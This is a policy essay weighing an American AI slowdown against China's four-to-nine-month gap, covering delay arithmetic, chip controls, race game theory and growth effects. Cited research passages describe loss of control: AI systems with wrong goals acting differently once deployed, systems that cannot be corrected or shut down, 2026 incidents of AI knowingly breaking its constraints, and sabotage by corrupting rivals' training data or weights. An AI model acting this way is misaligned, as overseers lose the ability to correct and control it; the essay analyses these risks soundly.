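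Kimi K3 did worse at hacking than at programming. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. These preliminary results suggest that China is further behind in hacking, which has obvious military value, than the popular rankings imply. The testers did not estimate the gap in months.

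Percentages can also make a gap look smaller than it is. Two models that both score above 90% on a test will be less than 10 points apart, even if one is much better at harder work. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. Abiri relied on an earlier figure of this kind, a gap that fell from nine to two percent in 13 months. Scores alone do not show how many months the weaker developer needs to catch up.

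Nearly all the estimates in months measure how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. Someone considering a pause needs a forecast of how long China would take to reach today's American level. Scaling01 estimated from the trends in July that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview about nine to 11 months after its April release. This is roughly double the backward-looking gap for Kimi K3, partly because American models had been improving faster. The forecast implies that American developers could have stopped at Mythos Preview for most of a year before China caught up. But it has wide error bars and assumes that China's progress would have continued at its old pace.

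Comparisons of public models also leave out models that companies haven't released. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company's partners did. Chinese developers may hold back models too, though scaling01 suspects that American companies' longer safety testing hides about another month of the US lead.

The estimates have kept changing. In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). By 4 December it trailed the best closed models on that index by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026), probably because American companies had since released stronger models. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are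 under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) estimated that the gap could be as long as nine months. Most serious estimates for 2026 fall between four and nine months, so the premise that China is close behind is well supported.

### What a delay would cost

If a delay adds its full length to development time and China carries on as before, the American lead shrinks by the length of the delay. Reviews of 30 and 90 days have come up in Washington's debate. The table shows how much of the lead would be lost to each of these reviews and to a six-month pause.

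| American lead | 30-day review | 90-day review | Six-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 25% | 75% | 150% |
| 6 months | 17% | 50% | 100% |
| 9 months | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 12 months | 8% | 25% | 50% |

A figure above 100% means China would move ahead. Sacks himself estimates the lead at six to nine months. A 30-day review would use up 11 to 17 percent of that, and a 90-day review 33 to 50 percent. A six-month pause could use up all of it, so the security argument is much stronger against a pause than against a short review.

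Even these figures overstate the harm from most reviews, because the developer can usually keep working on its next model. It loses some staff time, some income and what it would have learned from customers, but not a month of research. The government can also use the model during the review, so its cyber defenders need not wait for the public release.

Reviews would slow development much more if a developer had to finish each one before it could start training the next model. Suppose a company would otherwise complete a new model every three months. A 30-day review after each model would stretch the cycle to four months, so the fourth model would arrive after 16 months instead of 12. The pace of development would fall by a quarter.

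Unlike a fixed delay, a slower pace of development would shrink the American lead further each year. If American developers worked at three-quarters of their normal speed and Chinese developers at full speed, the United States would lose three months of its lead each year. A six-month lead would last two years and a nine-month lead three. At half speed, the six-month lead would last one year. People who favour a permanent cap on training therefore face a stronger objection about China than people who favour a single short pause.

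### Would China slow down as well?

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that China's progress is independent of America's. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* reports the opposite view, which compares the United States to a speedboat towing a water-skier. On this view, a US slowdown would slow China even without China's agreement, because China would have less to copy.

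Suppose a slowdown delays American developers by *d* months and, through the follower effect, a fraction *f* of that delay passes on to China. An American lead of *L* months then shrinks to *L* − (1 − *f*)*d*. Nobody has measured *f*, but if it were 0.5, for example, a six-month slowdown would cut a six-month lead to three months (6 − 0.5 × 6), and the slowdown would have to last a year to use up the whole lead. For the six-month slowdown, the remaining lead could range from zero, if none of the delay passed on, to the full six months, if all of it did.

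The best evidence that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones somewhat is distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. In the AEI article, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute describes how Chinese developers open accounts with American companies, send huge numbers of questions and collect the replies. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says China relies on distillation because its computing power is limited, at about a tenth of America's.

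At least one Chinese developer slowed down when American companies made distillation harder in 2026. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes more than two months in which Chinese companies released only small, fast models while American companies released one flagship after another.

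Then Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro despite the new defences. 佘 treats this as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese progress is all copying. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to its own innovations, including a new training algorithm and a more efficient way to process long texts. A single model cannot settle the matter, especially one that builds on an earlier model from before or around the time the safeguards tightened. But it suggests that *f* is well below 1.

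Chinese developers can also learn from American ideas without using an American model. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that reasoned at length before answering, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI kept the details secret, yet DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Knowing that an approach works saves a follower from many failed experiments, and published research helps more directly.

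American open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, probably help China less than they used to. When OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model scored about 140 on Epoch's index, while Alibaba had already released one that scored 145. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so an American slowdown would deprive China of few useful ones.

A spy who copied the weights of an American company's best model could immediately erase the lead, however fast the company was working. Aschenbrenner considered this one of the gravest dangers and wanted AI companies to adopt far stricter security. A pause could help prevent such theft if companies used it to secure their computers.

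The timing of the follower effect weakens it as an argument for a pause, because the effect does more to stop China from overtaking the United States than from catching up. During an American pause, Chinese developers could go on learning from models that American companies had already released. They would slow down mostly as they drew level and had nothing left to copy, not almost at once, as the speedboat comparison suggests. For a pause shorter than the lead, an *f* of 0.5 may therefore be optimistic.

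A 30-day review before release, by contrast, would also delay Chinese developers, because they cannot distil a model that they cannot use. The American developer could continue its research during the review, so the lead might stay the same or even grow slightly. The security argument is therefore a poor objection to pre-release testing.

### Protecting the lead with chip controls

A government can also extend its lead by slowing its rival. The United States has tried this since 2022 by restricting exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites another study's estimate that, under stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry.

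Chinese companies found ways around the controls, including renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, which avoided the need to import them. On 19 November 2026 a new Commerce Department rule began to require licences aimed at restricting this access. The Business Times reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Z.AI's delayed model could slip into 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule and the distillation safeguards as both restricting practices that Chinese developers have long relied on.

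Suppose, as another illustration, that the restrictions halved the pace of Chinese development for a year. China would make six months' progress in 12 months, and the American lead would grow by six months. That would offset a six-month American pause, even if the pause itself did not slow China at all. Moonshot's forecast is not proof that the effect will be this large, because it concerns one company and the complete loss of overseas access, and a longer interval between releases could also mean a bigger improvement each time. But it shows that a slowdown need not mean losing the lead if a government combines it with effective controls.

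The White House has not always protected this advantage. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology and deprive Huawei of customers. Even so, the decision is hard to justify if every month of the lead is decisive.

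A longer lead would not necessarily make the White House more willing to slow down. Aschenbrenner would use some of the extra months for safety work, but an official who simply wants to be as far ahead as possible would keep the whole lead. Chip controls weaken the argument against a slowdown, but they do much less to make one likely.

### Could China catch up by its own efforts?

China has talented researchers, cheap and plentiful energy, and a government that has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. If these were enough to reach the frontier, an American slowdown would give China time to catch up even if it had nothing left to copy. Some observers also worry that export controls push Chinese companies to make better use of the chips they have and to build their own.

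Chinese developers appear to be getting more out of limited computing power, and an American pause would not take those gains away. Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, on 23 November 2026, and says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

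Anthropic replies that better methods multiply computing power but cannot replace it. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company with ten times as many chips can run more experiments and discover more improvements. This advantage should grow as AI models take over more of the research. Anthropic also points out that China's big state chip programmes began years before the export controls and still have not produced enough advanced chips. China lacks the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon, and it cannot yet make large quantities of the fast memory that AI chips need.

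This reply is more convincing if both countries develop AI at full speed than if America stops. A developer with a tenth of its rival's computing power will struggle to overtake a rival that uses all its chips. But much of the rival's advantage disappears if it leaves those chips idle or is barred from using them to train larger models. Chinese developers would still need time to find improvements that nobody had yet demonstrated, and the chip controls would lengthen that time. But a pause of a year or more that China did not join would put most of a four-to-nine-month lead at risk, unless the controls held back Chinese developers much more than they had before November 2026.

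## Does winning an AI race make a country safer?

The United States could lose most of its lead during a long pause, but this is a reason not to pause only if losing the lead would be worse than the risks of developing AI quickly. This last premise of the security argument is the hardest to test, because governments have experience of falling behind a rival in military technology, but nobody has yet lost control of an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

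The idea that strength brings safety is much older than AI. Abiri, a law professor, cites the political scientist A.F.K. Organski, who argued that peace is most likely when one side is much stronger, because the strong side can get what it wants without fighting and the weak side would be foolish to attack. If Organski was right, a large American lead in AI should make war with China less likely. But a lead over China would do little against dangers from other sources.

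### Dangers that a lead does not remove

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems as separate threats to national security. Its example of terrorism is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The cult had limited expertise, yet it killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000. A capable AI model, whether American or Chinese, could guide a similar group through designing a virus, obtaining the materials and spreading it, and the virus would keep multiplying after the attack.

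Advocates of speed can reply that the best models also help defenders, as the makers of Firefox found with Mythos Preview. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree, since frequently updated software can withstand attacks well. But power grids and waterworks may run for years with known flaws. The reply is also weaker for biology than for web browsers, because developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a virus.

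A country can also win the race and then have its AI stolen. Hendrycks and colleagues think a foreign agency needs only one undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, to spy on most AI companies. Better security also has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman (2024) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that cutting computers off from outside networks and watching staff closely could deter talented researchers, while gathering the work in one guarded place would make it easier to destroy.

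Loss of control means that people can no longer meaningfully constrain what an AI system does. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways it could happen. Companies and armies might come to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would be impractical, or somebody might release a dangerous system on purpose. AI might also take over AI research and improve faster than its safeguards. Even a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress in a year, and they thought that starting such a process at full speed with the safeguards of 2025 would probably lead to loss of control.

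An accident of this kind would endanger every country, including those that had slowed their own AI development. An American slowdown could not prevent such an accident in China, so an advocate of speed might want the more careful country to develop advanced AI first. That would reduce the risk only if the leading country stayed careful while racing.

### The case against trading safety rules for speed

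In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri coins the phrase "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a month of extra speed does more for national security than oversight could. He thinks the belief rests on three assumptions:

- A burst of speed produces a lasting lead.
- Safety rules slow companies down enough to matter in the race.
- Reaching the frontier first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

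He rejects them all. He doubts that a lead would last because Chinese developers have caught up so quickly. He disputes the claim that rules are a heavy burden with examples from other industries. The median time American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to about 9.9 months after 2012, as the regulator worked to fixed deadlines and charged drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. He adds that China has rules too, and that a compulsory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. He concedes that bad rules do harm. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American banking law after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and harmed small banks most.

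These examples show that an industry can operate under well-designed rules, but they don't show that a substantial slowdown would do little harm. By most estimates, a 9.9-month review would last longer than the entire American lead.

Abiri tests whether speed brings security against a timetable of AI risks that Amodei gave the Senate in 2023. In its first year or so, the main dangers are disinformation and cyberattacks. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed share prices down. Abiri wants the law to require labels that record where a picture came from, and to make platforms disclose how their algorithms spread content and pay for some of the harm. Companies have voluntarily promised some of these measures but have rarely carried them out on a large scale.

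On a horizon of one to three years, Abiri worries most about biological weapons. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and test models before release, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Beyond three years, a company in a hurry might deploy a system that is as capable as a person and that the company could not correct or shut down. Abiri argues that at every stage deregulation removes protection at home, while rivals soon obtain the same technology. He calls this deregulation mutually assured because each country that cuts its rules gives the others a reason to cut theirs.

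Advocates of speed argue that democracies must build the most powerful systems first so that their values prevail. Abiri replies that leaks would soon put modified copies in other hands, so being first would not keep the technology safe. Advocates also argue that researchers cannot learn to control advanced systems without having them to study. Abiri replies that researchers lack understanding, not access, and points to genetic engineering, where scientists paused some experiments in the 1970s, agreed on containment rules in 1975 and went back to work. This second reply is weaker, because people usually come to understand a technology by studying it. Still, researchers can study a model inside a laboratory without the company selling it untested.

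Abiri has more trouble with the objection that American rules do not bind Chinese developers. A terrorist who cannot get help from an American model might download a Chinese one. Abiri's answer is international coordination, which no government can bring about alone. His case against scrapping safety rules in the name of security is convincing, but it gives much less support to a long pause that only the United States observes.

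### Three risks of racing

Racing could also make relations with China more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three risks: a rival could overtake the United States, the race could start a war, and humanity could lose control of AI.

The United States risks being overtaken because at most one side can win, and that side might be China. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence yet. They see little public talk of such a goal and none of the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and they fear that American talk of a race could persuade Beijing to join one. The evidence is mixed. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes an American Enterprise Institute article that points to Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who in 2025 announced a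 roadmap to superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. This is one company's plan rather than a government programme, but private companies lead the American effort too.

An AI race could lead to war in several ways. If armies automate their decisions, leaders have less time to think in a crisis. AI is also harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so both sides might expect to win. And a state that expected to fall permanently behind might attack while it still could, perhaps over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

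Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a government would start such a war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect those weapons even from a superintelligent opponent. If he is right, the loser of the race could still retaliate and so would have less reason to strike first.

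The third risk, loss of control, starts with a weakness in how developers train AI. They reward a system for behaving well, but the same behaviour can come from many goals, and a system with the wrong goal may act differently once people use it. Rendall and colleagues cite incidents in 2026 in which AI systems knowingly broke the rules meant to constrain them. A race would leave less time to solve this problem, draw money and staff away from safety research, and discourage countries from sharing what they learn. It also gives the least cautious developer the most influence, because if ten companies judge whether a step is safe and nine hold back, the tenth can still take it.

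Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead to work on safety is the best reply from the other side. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan requires China to wait while America pulls ahead, and a US government that cares enough about safety to use the time. In their view, the Trump administration has shown little such concern. They suggest that the leader give away its safety research, which would be a smaller sacrifice. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too.

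### If the prize is decisive, why would a rival wait?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing fails on its own assumptions. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. China would then, they argue, see an American project to build it as a threat to its existence. If Chinese spies could steal the results, the United States would gain no lead. If they could not, China would have a strong reason to attack before the project was complete.

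The United States could escape this dilemma if China failed to grasp the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could also try to hide the project, though huge data centres are hard to conceal. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and neither country would have time for safety. Katzke and Futerman add that a system able to defeat a great power's army would give the few people who controlled it enormous power at home, so an American victory could damage the democracy it was meant to protect.

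An advocate of speed can respond by dropping the claim that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Many in Washington want only a general technological advantage over China, and Katzke and Futerman accept that this need not involve a race to superintelligence. Steady improvement in the economy and the armed forces would give China no obvious moment to attack. But if the advantage is modest, coming second is bearable, and it becomes harder to argue that the country must accept grave risks to come first. Fearon's confidence in nuclear deterrence also weakens that argument, because it makes both war and defeat look less frightening.

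### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that the United States and China would each stop the other's bid for dominance. A government would begin by spying on the rival project. It could then secretly corrupt the training data or weights to make the finished model worse than expected. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the project's cooling and power systems and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres. A state that expected such attacks would have little reason to try for dominance. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe the two countries are already in it.

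They argue that keeping the stand-off stable would require each side to make clear what would provoke an attack, build its data centres far from cities, and accept some inspection so that the other could tell ordinary AI services from a dangerous project. They also advise against fortifying data centres, and compare this restriction to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences.

The proposal does not fit neatly into either camp. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause, because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger it. They also reject a crash programme to build superintelligence first, because China would sabotage it. But they want the United States to make more of its own chips and adopt AI widely in its armed forces.

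Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object in *Against racing to AGI* that sabotage could escalate into open conflict. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack. An advocate of speed would add that neither country is likely to bomb a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like commercial research, so the threat is partly a bluff and the United States should protect its data centres and carry on. That is a fair criticism of the proposal as a way to keep the peace, but carrying on is a less comforting plan because a frightened rival's remaining options would be more violent. Foreign saboteurs might also slow an industry that its own government refuses to slow.

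### A race between two states

A simple game shows how these disagreements can lead sensible governments to opposite conclusions. Two equal states each choose to race or hold back. A state that races alone wins, and if both make the same choice they tie. A win is worth 10 points, a loss −10 and a tie 0. A catastrophe takes a further 100 points from each state. Its probability is *q* if both race, *r* if only one does, and zero if neither does.

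If both states race, each has an expected payoff of −100*q*. If only one races, its expected payoff is 10 − 100*r* and the other's is −10 − 100*r*. If neither races, both get 0. The table shows these payoffs for three sets of probabilities. All the numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones.

| *q* | *r* | Both race | Lone racer | Lone abstainer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
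| 0.05 | 0.03 | −5 | 7 | −13 | Race, whatever the other does |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | −20 | −2 | −22 | Copy the other |
| 0.30 | 0.12 | −30 | −2 | −22 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

When catastrophe is unlikely, each state does better by racing. Its payoff is 7 instead of 0 if its rival holds back, and −5 instead of −13 if its rival races. Both therefore race and end up with −5, although each would get 0 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and many advocates of speed have this situation in mind.

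With *q* at 0.20 and *r* at 0.12, racing alone is no longer attractive, because victory is not worth a 12% chance of catastrophe. But if the other state is racing, joining it is slightly better than losing. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and think it fits superintelligence best. How much trust a state needs depends on the payoffs. With these numbers, it should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, mutual restraint is so valuable that a chance of just over 11% that the other state will hold back is enough. Whether the two governments could check on each other is a separate problem.

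With *q* at 0.30, a state should hold back even if its rival races. It would lose, but holding back would cut the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 12%. The familiar argument that China will race anyway is therefore incomplete, because even if it is true, the United States still has to consider how much danger it would add by racing too. In this game, joining a race makes sense only if it raises the chance of catastrophe by less than ten percentage points.

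The ten-point threshold depends on how the value of winning compares with the harm of catastrophe, which people also disagree about. If victory were worth 50 and defeat −50, racing would be best in all three cases. If catastrophe were valued at −1,000 instead of −100, holding back would be best in all three, even at probabilities of 3% and 5%.

Governments have made both kinds of judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat as worse than the risk of nuclear war. By contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million when scientists on the American atomic bomb project wondered whether a test might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman apply the slogan's reasoning to AI by imagining a government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance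 that China will build it otherwise. If the government considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead.

So people disagree about whether to race largely because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be. Two people can agree about China's progress and intentions and still want opposite policies. A single government that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely can also start a race. If it puts the chance at 5%, it will race, and a rival that puts the chance at 20% will then do best to follow.

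### Unequal leads, theft and companies

The states in this game are equal, but the United States is ahead. Roussel and colleagues, some of whom work for an institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, published a more elaborate game that allows for a lead. They assume that a racer who wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. In a winner-takes-all contest between equals, their formulas imply that two states could settle on a mutual pause once catastrophe was about 1.6 times as bad as victory was good. It would have to be nearly nine times as bad before either would pause while the other raced. (Both figures assume fairly little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.)

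A lead makes the stronger state more willing to pause and the weaker state less willing. In this model, if the stronger state would win 88% of the time when both behaved alike, it would pause even against a racing rival once catastrophe was about 1.4 times as bad as victory was good. The weaker state would keep racing against a paused leader until catastrophe was about 3.6 times as bad. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it, which is what American officials fear. But the paused leader still wins 62% of the time, so it gives up less than it would by halting completely.

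Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly recognize how much harm a catastrophe would do, which makes a pause more plausible. Their evidence includes Biden's 2023 order and the creation of the AI Safety Institute. Trump has since revoked the order and renamed the institute, so the trend is much less clear in Washington than they suggest.

The risk of theft makes racing less attractive than the simple game implies. If China could copy the winning model, an American victory would be closer to a tie, and the danger of catastrophe would remain. Competition between companies makes restraint harder. Even if a president preferred to hold back, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have reasons to hurry without a binding rule. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more states to their model would also leave less room for a pause.

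Both games also omit the option of continuing to develop AI under stricter safety rules, which is the choice that matters most for ordinary regulation. If both states race and the chance of catastrophe is 20%, rules that halved this chance would raise each state's expected payoff by 10, as much as the difference between a tie and a defeat. An American government that expected China to race could therefore gain from such rules even if they reduced its lead somewhat.

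## How much does economic growth weigh in the decision?

An American president would have reasons to resist a slowdown even if China gave up on advanced AI. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which creates work for builders and electricians. Investors have bid up the shares of the companies involved, and shareholders spend some of their gains and pay tax on them. Data-centre spending itself brings in less tax for now, because a 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. A president can also take credit for a boom while in office, but few voters would credit him with preventing a catastrophe.

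Two of Trump's remarks about the economy in autumn 2026 do not depend on China. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that in late October he pointed reporters to the latest growth figures and said the country was "doing unbelievably well". Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that a month earlier he mocked AI executives for requesting regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

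### Growth as a security need

Official policy combines economic and security arguments. In his January 2025 order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump made it national policy to keep America dominant in AI for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". He did not rank these aims or explain what officials should do when they conflict.

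The AI Action Plan that followed in July 2025 presents growth as a source of security. The text archived in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) calls the power grid both the lifeblood of the economy and "a cornerstone of national security". It promises that new chip factories will create well-paid jobs and protect the country's supplies from foreign disruption. It also recommends agreements that would give the military priority access to computing in commercial data centres during an emergency.

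American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy founded by a former national security adviser to Trump, quotes the plan as linking the benefits of leading in AI to having "the largest AI ecosystem". If the industry's size matters, any rule that shrinks it seems to weaken security, even if American models remain the best. This is partly true, because a country with more chips and electricity can run more AI in a war, but the same reasoning could justify almost any favour to the industry.

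Cases where growth and security conflict reveal more about the White House's priorities than documents that list both as aims. When Trump let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, he put sales ahead of a security risk. In June 2026 his administration did the opposite when it blocked two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks over fears of cyberattacks. That decision put only one company's income at stake, and only for a short time. Neither case shows what the White House would do if security required a long and expensive slowdown of the whole industry.

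### How much of America's growth comes from AI?

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Output rose by about 1.1% in those three months, which would amount to 4.3% if the pace lasted a year. The government raised its estimate of the annual rate from an initial 3.4% because of stronger consumer spending and business investment, including the AI build-out.

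Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027. Some of this money goes abroad or pays for things other than AI.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment had added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). How much of that reflects American production depends on imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it by adding up spending, including investment, and subtracting imports. A $1 million server from Taiwan adds $1 million to investment and $1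 million to imports, so its direct effect on American GDP is zero.

In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter US growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports an estimate that imports of AI equipment subtracted about 1.5 percentage points. It links the surge in imports partly to a tariff due in December, which gave importers a reason to buy early.

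AI investment's direct contribution to the 4.3% may therefore have been close to zero once we subtract imported equipment. This excludes the construction of data centres and power stations, which Chinn's comparison does not show separately. The popular view that AI investment is driving economic growth is misleading if it rests on the 1.3 points alone.

AI may do more for growth by raising share prices than through spending on servers. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), the economist Dean Baker calculates that total wages rose only 0.6% over the year after inflation, too little to explain the rapid growth in consumer spending. He thinks richer households are spending more because their shares have gained value. If he is right, a president has more to fear from a fall in the stock market than from a few cancelled server orders.

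### What would a 20 percent cut cost?

A rough estimate of the direct loss needs three numbers:

loss of growth = cut in investment × AI investment as a share of GDP × share of the spending that goes to domestic production

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs's estimate that American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a difference equal to 2.1% of GDP. This estimate is conservative because it leaves out buildings. Goldman also counts more than $1 trillion in AI-related capital spending by companies worldwide in 2026, which would be about 3% of American GDP if it all took place in the United States. The true share of American GDP probably lies between 2.1% and 3%.

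Google's accounts help to estimate the third number, the share of spending that pays for domestic production. In the third quarter, about 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment and 35% on data centres. If companies import all the equipment and build the data centres with American labour and materials, the share is 35%. It could be nearer 50%, because some equipment is American and American designers earn profits on chips made abroad.

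The table shows how many percentage points a 20% cut in investment would take off one year's growth, compared with a year of flat investment.

| AI investment as a share of GDP | 35% domestic | 50% domestic | Ignoring imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 3.0% | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Adjusted for imports, the direct loss is about 0.15 to 0.3 percentage points. Growth has averaged 3.1% since 1947, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). A loss of this size would reduce that to between 2.8% and 2.95%, a change voters might not notice.

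But companies plan to increase investment. A rise from about $730 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027 would be 37%. If AI investment as a whole fell by 20% instead, the shortfall from the expected level would equal 57% of the present total, and growth would be about 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points lower than expected. Growth would suffer mainly in the year of the cut. Once investment settled at a lower level, it would stop reducing growth, although the economy would remain smaller than expected.

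Falling share prices could add to the damage. If a slowdown took $5 trillion off the value of American households' shares, and households spent three cents less for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by $150 billion. That is about 0.45% of GDP, more than the direct loss in the table. Other industries would make up some of the loss, because they would face less competition from AI projects for workers and money. Baker notes that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025 and that some businesses cannot find construction workers.

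A slowdown of frontier AI could cut investment by much less or much more than 20%. A 30-day review before release would hardly affect it, and under a cap on training, companies would still want chips to run existing models for customers. But investors might withdraw much more than 20% if they were paying mainly for the prospect of better models.

The long-run stakes are larger and harder to estimate. If better models would eventually add one percentage point to annual growth, a six-month delay would leave the economy about 0.5% smaller at each later date than it would have been without the delay. At the economy's present size, that is a loss of about $165 billion a year, which is a serious cost if AI does raise growth by that much.

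### Economic reasons to slow down

So far the productivity statistics do not show a gain on that scale. After the first estimate for the third quarter, Baker expected productivity growth of slightly over 2% a year, slower than in the 1990s technology boom. According to the Census Bureau figures that Goldman uses, 25% of American workplaces use AI. The Action Plan itself attributes AI's unused potential to "limited and slow adoption" rather than a shortage of models. If that is still true, a pause would cost businesses less than the calculation above suggests. Supporters of speed can reply that newer models need less help from people, so they should be easier to adopt.

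The jobs figures favour the industry for now. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend, up from 212,000 in the estimate from around the start of June. It also counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff count leaves out jobs that companies chose not to fill, and the construction jobs end when the buildings are complete. In June, Goldman estimated that AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month.

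A president who slowed the build-out would put visible construction jobs at risk to protect office workers, many of whom don't yet know whether AI threatens them. In its longer forecast, Goldman projects that AI could displace one in 11 workers and finds that companies have tended to delay such layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). This gives the White House another reason to fear a slump, including one caused by its own efforts to make AI safer.

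Data centres also use a lot of electricity, and many residents fear this will raise their bills. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, describes data centres as a focus for wider worries about the cost of living, and reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures went against data centres. This opposition is more likely to produce rules about where companies build and who pays for power lines than a limit on AI training. Enough local refusals could still slow frontier development by leaving companies short of computing power.

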